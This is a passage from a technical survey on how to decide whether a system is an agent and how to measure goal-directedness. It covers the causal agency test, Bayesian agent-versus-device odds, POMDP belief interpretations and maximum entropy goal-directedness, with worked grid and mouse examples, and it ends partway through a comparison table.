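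Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the opposite problem, a change in consequences that had no detectable effect. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as different policies, and the choices were consistent enough to predict further ones with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Blind judges preferred the work written for an outcome the model had ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models were able to write better, since work written after an instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

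These models respond to the outcomes when the decision in the graph is which outcome to pick, but mostly don't when the decision is how well to write, apart from the harmful cases. Asking whether a model is an agent is too coarse for results like these, and an answer should specify which behaviour responds to which consequences.

The in-context results are good evidence that some language models, considered together with their context, meet the rough definition of an agent for some changes. If following a fixed rule for turning text into more text disqualified a model with fixed weights, it might also disqualify a person who changes plans after reading a sentence, since one could describe the person as following a fixed rule for turning experiences into actions. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because telling them about a change is enough to make them adapt, so it would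 be inconsistent to refuse the same evidence from a language model. To meet the stricter condition for a terminal edge, the model's response would also have to disappear when the model learned that its actions no longer made any difference.

### When the algorithm is wrong

Some changes in the verdict have causes other than a change in the description. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a utility, and the algorithm merges them into a single agent because it can distinguish decision-makers only by their utilities. The game violates the correctness theorem's first assumption, that no two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues call this merging incorrect. Stating the variables more carefully doesn't fix it, because the variables were not in dispute.

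One suggestion is that a condition on memory might help tell one agent from two. Suppose a person who wants tea or coffee can only tap a red mug or a blue one, and a robot then brings a drink. Which mug the person should tap depends on how the robot interprets the colours, and how the robot should interpret them depends on which mug the person taps for tea, so the two decision rules form a loop. A single agent that remembered what it wanted would not need a colour code, so a loop suggests that there are two agents. But this condition might also count a forgetful person who leaves notes for the next morning as two agents.

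The thermometer graphs don't conflict, because each modeller can accept the others' results after learning which variables they used. However, a modeller who includes both the actor and the critic but treats only the critic as an agent will draw a false conclusion about what the system is trying to influence. A verdict is relative to a description if changing the description changes what the verdict is about, and it is an error if it is false of the description it was meant for.

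### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues give several rules for choosing variables:

- Each variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either as a way for an agent to have influence or as something valuable in itself.
- It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism.
- The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping.
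- No value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another.
- The modeller should say whether each variable is an ordinary variable or a mechanism, and should distinguish a utility from something that is only useful for achieving it.

These rules exclude many bad models. The fourth, for example, prevents a modeller from giving the mouse's position and "the mouse is on the right" separate variables, because no experiment could set the first to left and the second to true. The fifth is partly a response to an earlier paper that Everitt co-wrote, which caused some confusion by drawing an agent's policy as though it were an ordinary variable.

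The rule about measuring and changing variables probably narrows the choice most in practice. A modeller who wants to include a language model's "desire to help" has to explain how to set it to different levels and how to change what it depends on.

But all three thermometer graphs can satisfy every rule, as can both correct graphs of the actor-critic system. The first rule makes the choice depend on the modeller's interests. Kenton and colleagues say the level of detail is particularly important and may affect whether the procedure finds any agents, but they give no rule for setting it.

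A reasonable addition would be to start with the most detailed graph on which the experimenter can run the experiments. Someone who knows how the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading affect one another can work out what a modeller would find after leaving one of them out, but can't work out the reading's role from studying only the blueprint and the thermometer. In cases like this, one can convert results from one frame to another, as with the train passenger's speed. Kenton and colleagues leave removing and merging variables for later work, apart from the slot-machine example. Even a general method would not help with two graphs that can't both be derived from a single more detailed graph.

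Once people agree on the variables and on how to change them, the remaining disagreements are about facts. Two modellers might both include the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, and agree to tell the designer about a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit before the drawing begins. If they disagree about whether this will change the blueprint, they can tell the designer and check the drawing.

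## Can an observer compute the odds that a system is an agent?

The causal test needs an experimenter who can change the world and wait for the system to respond, so an observer who can only watch needs another method. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes one that gives the probability that a system is an agent. It turns Dennett's intentional stance into one of two rival hypotheses about the system and uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each predicts what the system did.

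### Devices and agents

"Agents and Devices" defines a device as a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an agent as a system described by the goal it optimises. Any system fits both descriptions, but often one is much simpler. Newton's laws are the simpler description of a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, only reacts to the position on the board. But "it wants to win at go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to specify those reactions.

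The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. If M_d is the probability that the device hypothesis gave to the observed actions, and M_g is the probability that the agent hypothesis gave to them, then

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each hypothesis is a mixture, or weighted average, of the predictions of many devices or many goals. A mixture that could have fitted almost any behaviour gains little support from fitting the behaviour that occurred.

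Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a system moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses its move according to its last move and what lies ahead in that direction, which can be a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts. The observer doesn't know how likely the device is to make each move in each context, and averages over all the possibilities. Each context then contributes the factor

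3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

where n is the number of times the context came up and n₁ to n₄ count how often the system made each move in it. M_d is the product of these factors.

An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent usually picks one of them, at random if several are equally good, but makes a wrong move with some unknown probability. Averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1 gives the likelihood of T moves, of which T₊ were best moves:

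(1/c₁ × 1/c₂ × … × 1/c_T) × 1/(T + 1) × T₊! (T − T₊)! / T!

If a move was one of the best, c is the number of best moves available at that point. Otherwise, c is the number of wrong moves. M_g averages this likelihood over the candidate goals.

### Eight moves to a balloon

Suppose a system is on open floor and its last move was to the right. It then moves right four times and up four times, which takes it to a balloon. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that devices can't tell a balloon from empty floor.

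- **Device.** The context "floor ahead, last move right" comes up five times, with four moves right and one up, which gives 3! × 4! × 1! / 8! = 1/280. The context "floor ahead, last move up" comes up three times, always with a move up, which gives 3! × 3! / 6! = 1/20. The product is 1/5,600, or about 0.00018.
- **Agent.** For the first four moves, right and up are equally good, which gives (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. After that, only up is best. All eight moves were best moves, so the remaining factor is 1/9 and the likelihood is 1/144. Dividing by four goals gives about 0.0017.

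The probability that the system is an agent is therefore at least 0.0017 / (0.0017 + 0.00018), or about 0.91. It is slightly higher if these moves also have some probability under the other three goals.

If the observer had considered 100 goals, and the other 99 predicted these moves so badly that they added almost nothing, the matching goal's share would fall to 0.00007 and the probability of agency to about 0.28. The probability falls because the observer spread the agent hypothesis over more goals, even though the system behaved the same way.

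The odds also depend on how the devices are described. In the actual set-up, devices can recognise balloons, so the last move, which the system makes while facing the balloon, has its own context. This halves the device likelihood.

| Candidate goals | Devices can't recognise balloons | Devices can recognise balloons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

All four figures are lower bounds, and the true value can be much higher because even goals that the system moves steadily away from can raise the probability of agency. If the other 99 balloons all lie below and to the left of the starting point, every move is wrong for each of those goals. The formula still gives each goal a likelihood of 1/2,304, more than twice that of the device hypothesis, because the range of error rates includes 1 and an agent that always errs is predictable. With devices that can't recognise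 balloons, the probability of agency would be 0.74 instead of 0.28, mostly because of these goals.

### Results on the grid

Orseau and colleagues report scores for several paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a likelihood, so a lower score means a higher likelihood, and a one-point difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
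|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

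The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a longer path gives the observer more moves to judge.

The path with a change of direction shows how much the odds depend on the observer's hypotheses. An observer who assumes that agents never change goals will be almost certain that this system is a device, while one who allows a change of goal, with a probability that shrinks over time, will be almost certain that it is an agent.

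The 0.92 for random moves is less informative than it looks, because the observer considered only two hypotheses. A third hypothesis, that the system picks each move with probability 1/4, would score 138.6 and be about 20 times as likely as the device hypothesis. A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The list of goals contained only balloons, so the observer could not consider whether the system wanted to avoid walls.

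The researchers chose these paths themselves, so the results show that the formula agrees with their intuitions in clear cases. They suggest comparing the formula with human judgements next.

An observer might try to avoid choosing the hypotheses by including all of them. Orseau and colleagues consider a mixture of every device that a computer program can describe, in which each extra bit of program length halves a device's weight. Some of those programs plan towards goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a planning program to the description. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can become. They suggest also penalising devices for computing time, since planning is slow. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for their planning time, so everything might then look like an agent, and the observer would have to compensate by penalising complicated goals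 more heavily.

They accept that the result is a subjective probability. It is still checkable, because two observers who agree on the hypotheses and their weights must get the same number. That number is the probability that the system is an agent, not its degree of agency, which is closer to what MacDermott and colleagues try to measure with maximum entropy goal-directedness.

### What watching can miss

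Kenton and colleagues make two objections. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the description of its policy is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it. The mouse on ice is an extreme case. Suppose an observer puts the mouse back in the middle before every round and records only whether it chooses left or right. If it chooses right in k of n rounds, the formulas for the device and the agent both give k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, so the probability of agency stays at exactly 0.5, even if the mouse chooses right a thousand times in a row.

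Their second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake accidental success for agency, as with the rock that happens to block a pipe. A clockwork toy that always moves four squares right and four up would get the same 0.91 as a system looking for the balloon.

This is a serious problem for a verdict based on one run, but more varied evidence would help. If someone moved the balloon to the lower left and the toy made the same eight moves again, the probability would fall from 0.91 to about 0.0003, assuming the other goals still add almost nothing. But moving the balloon is an intervention, so the observer would no longer be only watching.

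The two approaches can give different answers even with plenty of evidence. AlphaGo's policy network is a good candidate for an agent under the Bayesian method, but Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a policy that has stopped learning as an agent.

Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to judge whether a system has agency, for two reasons. One is that the best poker player can lose through bad luck. This is a problem for tests based on results, but not for the Bayesian method, which assesses the quality of each move rather than its outcome. The other is that systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside, and this objection does apply to the Bayesian method.

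### Reading internal states as beliefs

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor have developed a related approach to the question of when an observer can consistently treat a system as having beliefs and goals. In one version, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows how the system's internal states change, which they admit is a strong assumption. They ask whether describing the system as having goals is consistent with how it is known to work, rather than whether it improves predictions.

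A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from its inputs. In the definition, the system has internal states m and produces the output ω(m). After input i, it moves from m to m′ with probability μ(m′ | i, m). An interpretation of the system as solving a POMDP has two parts:

- A POMDP with the same inputs and outputs. If the hidden state is h and the action is a, then κ(h′, i | h, a) is the probability that the next hidden state is h′ and the next input is i, and r(h, a) is the reward.
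- A map ψ from internal states to beliefs, where ψ(h | m) is the probability that the system, when in state m, gives to hidden state h.

The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Beliefs follow Bayes' rule.** Whenever the interpretation allows input i after m, and m′ can follow, then for every h′

 ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σₕ Σₕ″ κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m).

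2. **Actions are optimal.** For every m, ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), where π\* is the policy that maximises expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Biehl and Virgo propose to call the system and the POMDP together an agent, so the machine alone is not one.

For example, suppose a robot mouse has two internal states, L and R. When it smells cheese from one side, it enters the matching state and then goes to that side. One consistent interpretation is that the mouse wants the cheese, and believes that the cheese moves to a random side every round and that the smell is right 90% of the time. State R then represents a 0.9 probability that the cheese is on the right. Another consistent interpretation is that the mouse wants to avoid the cheese and believes that the smell is wrong 90% of the time.

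The conditions still rule out some interpretations, such as one in which the mouse is gathering evidence about cheese that never moves. Under that interpretation, a second smell from the right should raise the mouse's belief that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to about 0.99. But the mouse is in state R after the first smell and after the second, and one state can't represent two beliefs.

The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so the same interpretations would apply in a room with no cheese. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which probably excludes every animal. Biehl and Virgo offer it as an example of what a definition could look like, and *Math for AI safety* still treats precise definitions of goal and belief as pending.

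Virgo and colleagues later replaced probabilities with sets of possibilities. They proved that an observer can interpret any good regulator (a system that can keep conditions within a chosen range) as having and updating beliefs about its environment, though these beliefs may be trivial.

### A goal for every deterministic system

The other version of the approach uses only outward behaviour. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer treats a success signal from the environment as the system's goal, and the system can't see this signal. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of producing success at least once.

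In this framework, beliefs and goals can't be fully separated. Suppose a first step leads to situation X with probability 0.9 and otherwise to Y, and the system can't tell which it is in. In X it has already succeeded once, and another success would require action A. In Y it hasn't yet succeeded, and a first success would require action B. The system should choose B, because its choice matters only in Y. An observer could therefore describe it as certain that it is in Y, although ordinary Bayesian updating would put the probability at 0.1.

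The framework attributes at least one goal to every system, so one might hope to pick out agents by a stricter test, such as being the only optimal policy for some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic. The proof has two parts:

- **Every deterministic policy passes.** The observer can again attribute the belief that any departure from the policy rules out success, with a 3/4 chance of success at every step until then. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at its third move has only three chances, and fails with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64.
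- **No random policy passes.** A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. The mouse that tosses a coin has a 0.50 chance of reaching the cheese, which is the average of 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left.

A rock passes this test and a coin-tossing mouse doesn't, so the test can't be used to recognise agents. McGregor and colleagues say their work casts doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

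The theorem doesn't refute the Bayesian method, because the method measures how probable a goal makes the behaviour, as well as whether some goal fits it. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves. Suppose an observer allows a tailor-made goal for each sequence, gives the goals equal weight and assumes that agents never err. Under the agent hypothesis, the path to the balloon then has a probability of 1/65,536, and the probability that the system is an agent is only about 0.08. So allowing contrived goals doesn't make everything look like an agent if the observer has to spread the weight over all of them. But the theorem does show that the method's ability to distinguish agents from devices comes from the choice of goals and weights.

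The result also changes if a system has limited memory. In one version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, the driver has to pass one exit and take the next, but can't tell them apart or remember passing the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. Turning with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and is the only optimal policy for a driver with no memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help explain why some attributions of beliefs and goals are more useful than others.

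## How can goal-directedness be given a number?

The Bayesian method of Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal. *Math for AI safety* points to the time horizon as a number that researchers can already use without defining a goal. The time horizon is the difficulty of the hardest tasks that an AI system still completes about half the time. It measures the system's capability without identifying what the system is trying to do.

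MacDermott and colleagues presented maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. MEG measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does.

### From a goal to a prediction

To test a goal by its predictions, one first has to know what behaviour it predicts. Assuming that the system acts optimally would be too strict, since a mouse that wants cheese can still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues instead allow for every level of competence:

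1. Pick the variables to treat as decisions, and a utility function to treat as the goal.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of a guess that gives every option the same probability.

Randomness here means entropy, which is higher the harder a choice is to predict. Measured in nats, which use natural logarithms, an even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69, an 80:20 choice 0.50 and a certain choice zero. Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a further justification, which is that predicting with the highest-entropy distribution that fits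 the data would minimise the expected loss if an opponent could choose the truth from all such distributions.

The entropy in step 2 covers only the system's own decisions, given what it knew when it made them. Gleave and Toyer show that including the environment's randomness would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. A mouse would then seem drawn to icy squares just because slipping makes its path harder to predict.

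The formula is

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ]

where m is one of the policies from step 2, D is a decision, O is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In a Markov decision process, exactly one policy is the most random for each attainable utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it has a "soft-optimal" form:

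m(d | s) = exp(β Q(s, d)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, d′))

The sum covers all the options d′ in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the policy picks better options. At zero it chooses at random, at infinity it always chooses a best option, and at minus infinity it always chooses a worst one. Q is the value of taking option d in state s. At the last step it equals the expected utility, and at earlier steps it is

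Qₜ(s, d) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′, d′)) ]

where s′ is the next state. The logarithm is a softened version of taking the best next option. With β at 1, a state that offers one option worth 1 counts as 1, but a state that offers two such options counts as 1.69. For positive β, the model policy therefore leans towards states that keep its options open.

MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is mostly used to find out which goal a system has, whereas MEG measures how well a given goal accounts for the system's behaviour.

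### A mouse that can see the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse in the middle of a dry floor, a different mouse from the one on ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its β is log 2, because exp(β) is then 2 and exp(−β) is 0.5, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

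- Average log probability under this policy: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50
- Average log probability under random guessing: log 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves towards it with probability 0.9 scores 0.37, so raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 adds nearly as much to the score as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

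MEG measures only the part of a system's regularity that the goal explains. A clockwork toy that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero here because it gets the cheese half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is a coin toss.

For larger problems, a computer can find β by repeatedly adjusting it according to the slope of the predictive score. This slope is the expected utility of the actual policy minus that of the model policy. For the 0.8 mouse, starting from β = 0, the slope is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Raising β by 0.6 gives a model policy with an expected utility of 0.54, so the next step is 0.06, and β settles at 0.69. The score has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. For a mouse that never errs, β grows without limit while the score approaches 0.69.

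MEG can also be interpreted as evidence. With a score of 0.19, each round typically multiplies the odds of the model policy over random guessing by about 1.2. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of about 47. For the mouse that never errs, the odds double each round and grow more than a millionfold after 20.

Observers who don't know a system's policy can replace the average in the formula with an average over recorded runs. MacDermott and colleagues call the result an unbiased estimate, but it is too high when there are few runs, because β is fitted to the same data. A mouse that chooses its direction by tossing a coin has a true score of zero, but after a single run it would score 0.69 whichever direction it took.

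### Moving the boundary

Suppose the floor is icy, so that the mouse always chooses to go towards the cheese but slips to the opposite side with probability 0.2. If its choice is the decision variable, its goal-directedness is 0.69, because no other choice does as well. If its position is the decision variable, its goal-directedness is 0.19, because the observer sees it reach the cheese only four times in five. These are the same two boundaries as before. The first leaves the mouse's feet outside the agent, and the second includes them.

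The table gives both scores for several kinds of ice, always for a mouse that chooses the side with the cheese.

| Probability of slipping | MEG of the choice | MEG of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Someone who records only positions can't distinguish a determined mouse on slippery ice from a careless one on a dry floor, so 0.19 is a fair summary of that evidence but not of the mouse's motives.

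In the middle column, the choice still scores 0.69 at a slip probability of 0.49, although it barely affects the mouse's chances, and the score drops to zero at exactly 0.5. MEG depends on whether a choice is better than the alternative, not on how much better it is. An observer who gives a mouse the full score for making the better choice on such slippery ice may be measuring a habit it learned on less slippery ice.

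### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they think any such measure should have.

The first is that multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Doubling the utilities to 2 for cheese and −2 for no cheese, for example, describes the same goal and only halves the best-fitting β. Simpler methods, such as fixing β at 1, lack this property. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, but it would lower the 0.8 mouse's advantage over guessing from 0.17 to −0.13.

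The second is that the score lies between zero and the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum. For ten choices among four options each, the maximum is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. Long tasks can produce higher scores than short ones because evidence can accumulate over more decisions.

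The third is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't influence. A mouse, for example, isn't goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, no matter how regularly it moves.

The first property has a drawback. The multiplier can be negative, so wanting cheese and wanting to avoid it, which differ only in sign, get the same score. This explains the last row of the table, where the mouse keeps choosing the side with the cheese even though the ice usually carries the mouse away from it. Similarly, a thermostat wired by mistake to a cooling unit would score as high for keeping a room warm as one wired correctly.

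MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random, which would give the faulty thermostat a score of −0.69. A later measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), also goes negative for worse-than-random behaviour. The sign matters in a safety check because it distinguishes a system that reliably does harm from one that reliably prevents it.

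### When the goal is unknown

An observer often has no particular utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of trying to change its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The observer can then choose a set of target variables, compute MEG for every utility function over them, and take the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only possibilities are that the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care, and wanting it always scores the same as wanting to avoid it.

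The targets can include variables the system doesn't affect. Suppose a robot fetches whatever its owner asks for. It may look aimless to an observer who records only what it fetches, since it brings a cup one day and a book the next. Its goal becomes visible if the targets also include the owner's request.

### Pseudo-terminal goals

Agents pursue many things only as a means to something else. Suppose a mouse that eats the cheese today will be full tomorrow with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't will be full with probability 0.3. If the mouse wants to be full tomorrow, it will act as if it valued eating the cheese at 0.9 and not eating it at 0.3. These values express the goal of eating the cheese on a different scale, so the mouse gets the same goal-directedness score for eating the cheese as for being full tomorrow.

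MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a system's decisions give no further information about a later target once some intermediate variables are known. Then the system's MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the target. They call these intermediate variables pseudo-terminal goals because they look like final goals. As in the example, the proof gives each intermediate outcome the average utility of what follows from it.

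The scores for a means and the end it serves can differ. Suppose a mouse always chooses cheddar over equally filling brie. It scores 0.69 for which cheese it gets but zero for being full tomorrow, because its choice doesn't affect how full it will be. A high score for a means is therefore weak evidence about the end it serves.

The theorem's condition is also easy to overlook. The mouse that sees the cheese scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but zero for its position, even though it must be on the cheese's side to get it. The mouse wants to be on the left half the time and on the right the other half, depending on where the cheese is, and a utility function over position alone can't express that. The theorem doesn't apply because, even when the mouse's position is known, its choice still gives information about whether it got the cheese. If the targets include the cheese's location as well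 as the mouse's position, the score returns to 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that researchers can find evidence of goal-directedness without looking arbitrarily far ahead, since a system with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps with safety testing, where it could be too late to act once a long-term plan has finished. The conclusion requires a description of tomorrow that covers every route by which today's decisions affect next week, which is easy to give on a grid but difficult in other settings.

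### Experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, but the top row between them is a cliff. At each step, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended with probability 0.3. It receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

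They calculated two scores for each policy. For the first, they used the true reward as the utility function. For the second, they searched for the best-fitting utility function over squares, represented by a small neural network, and averaged the score over several runs. Both scores are totals over all the moves, so they are much higher than the scores for a single choice.

The first experiment made a good policy increasingly random. With probability ε the agent made a random move, and otherwise it made the best one.

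| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, since an agent that makes its best move at least nine times in ten scores only 2.4 for the reward it is pursuing but 26.1 for another goal.

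The way MEG fits β probably explains this. The best-fitting model policy always earns the same average reward as the actual policy. An agent that walks beside a cliff and sometimes moves at random loses a lot of reward. A soft-optimal agent would have to move almost aimlessly to lose as much, so it predicts the actual agent's steady progress badly. A utility function that penalizes occasional blunders less fits much better. So an agent can score low for a particular goal because it makes a few mistakes that lose a lot of reward, of a kind the model policy doesn't make, and not only because it lacks direction.

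The second experiment kept the policies optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier. They explain that when many policies do well on a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to do so. The explanation is sensible, but the score doesn't fall at every step. It rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four.

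The other score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. This policy looks like that of an agent whose goal is to reach only those squares, which is a harder goal and so gives stronger evidence. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting utility function was the agent's own would think the agent's goal was narrower than it is.

In the first row, the best-fitting function scores lower than the true reward, although a search over a class that included the true reward should do at least as well. Unlike the search for β, the search for a utility function can stop before it finds the best one, and MacDermott and colleagues say it provides only a lower bound. If a search can miss the best function in an environment of 40 squares, a low score in a complicated environment is weak evidence that a system has no goal.

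### Cost and access

MacDermott and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop, and they warn that computing MEG may be intractable for larger problems. Computing MEG also takes more than recordings of what a system does, because finding the most random policy at each level of utility requires running other policies in the same environment. This is easy in a simulation but hard in a hospital or a stock market.

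Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by sampling a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's score is how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the second method, the policy scores 0.8/0.2 = 4.

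On 10,000 decision problems, each with 10 states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put in a state, followed by how many onward routes the state had. Policies with high scores stayed put less often. This approach neither needs nor provides a candidate goal. It can show that a policy resembles those that serve some goal, a weaker finding than MEG's.

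### Choosing what to measure

MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. At one extreme, the target is the system's own actions. Any deterministic policy then gets the maximum score if the utility function can take into account what the system observed, because one can always credit the policy with the goal of doing whatever it does in each situation. This goal resembles the contrived one in McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic systems. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

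Their solution is to leave actions out of the targets, as they did in CliffWorld by using utility functions over squares. But the trivial result can return if the actions leave a record in the world. If a mouse runs through snow and the targets include its footprints, a utility function over footprints can single out the path it took. Another solution they mention is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do with their weights.

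If the observer instead leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score means only that these variables provide little evidence.

The score also depends on which options the observer chooses to record. Suppose a mouse can run in four directions and picks one at random. If all four options are recorded, it scores zero. If the observer records only whether it ran towards the cheese, there are two options, and a random choice between them would pick the cheese half the time. The mouse runs towards the cheese only a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.13, the same as a mouse that deliberately avoids the cheese three times out of four. The correction for sign would make this −0.13, but the random mouse would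 still look as if it had a goal, because MEG's zero point is a random choice among the recorded options.

Another problem is that MEG covers only the situations a system actually encounters. Suppose two robots have identical rules except for their first move. That move takes one into a room where it always heads for the cheese, and the other into a room where it wanders at random. After 100 choices between two directions, the first scores about 69 and the second about zero. Both scores are correct for what happened, but they are misleading as descriptions of the robots, because each robot would have behaved like the other if it had entered the other room.

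MacDermott and colleagues think looking inside a system could help with both the choice of variables and changes of situation, though in 2024 they considered the methods immature. They hope to apply MEG to a neural network's internal states, using utility functions that take those states as input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues for examining internal states, because a system that consistently fails may lack ability rather than goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the more basic objection that such scores describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

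### MEG and the causal test

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer based on how a system would respond if its actions had different effects, while MEG gives a number based on what the system does under the actual effects of its actions. The table compares the two approaches on five cases, using a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The ice is the original kind, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten.

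| System | Agent under the causal test? | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse that learns where the cheese usually is and always chooses that side | Yes | 0.69 |
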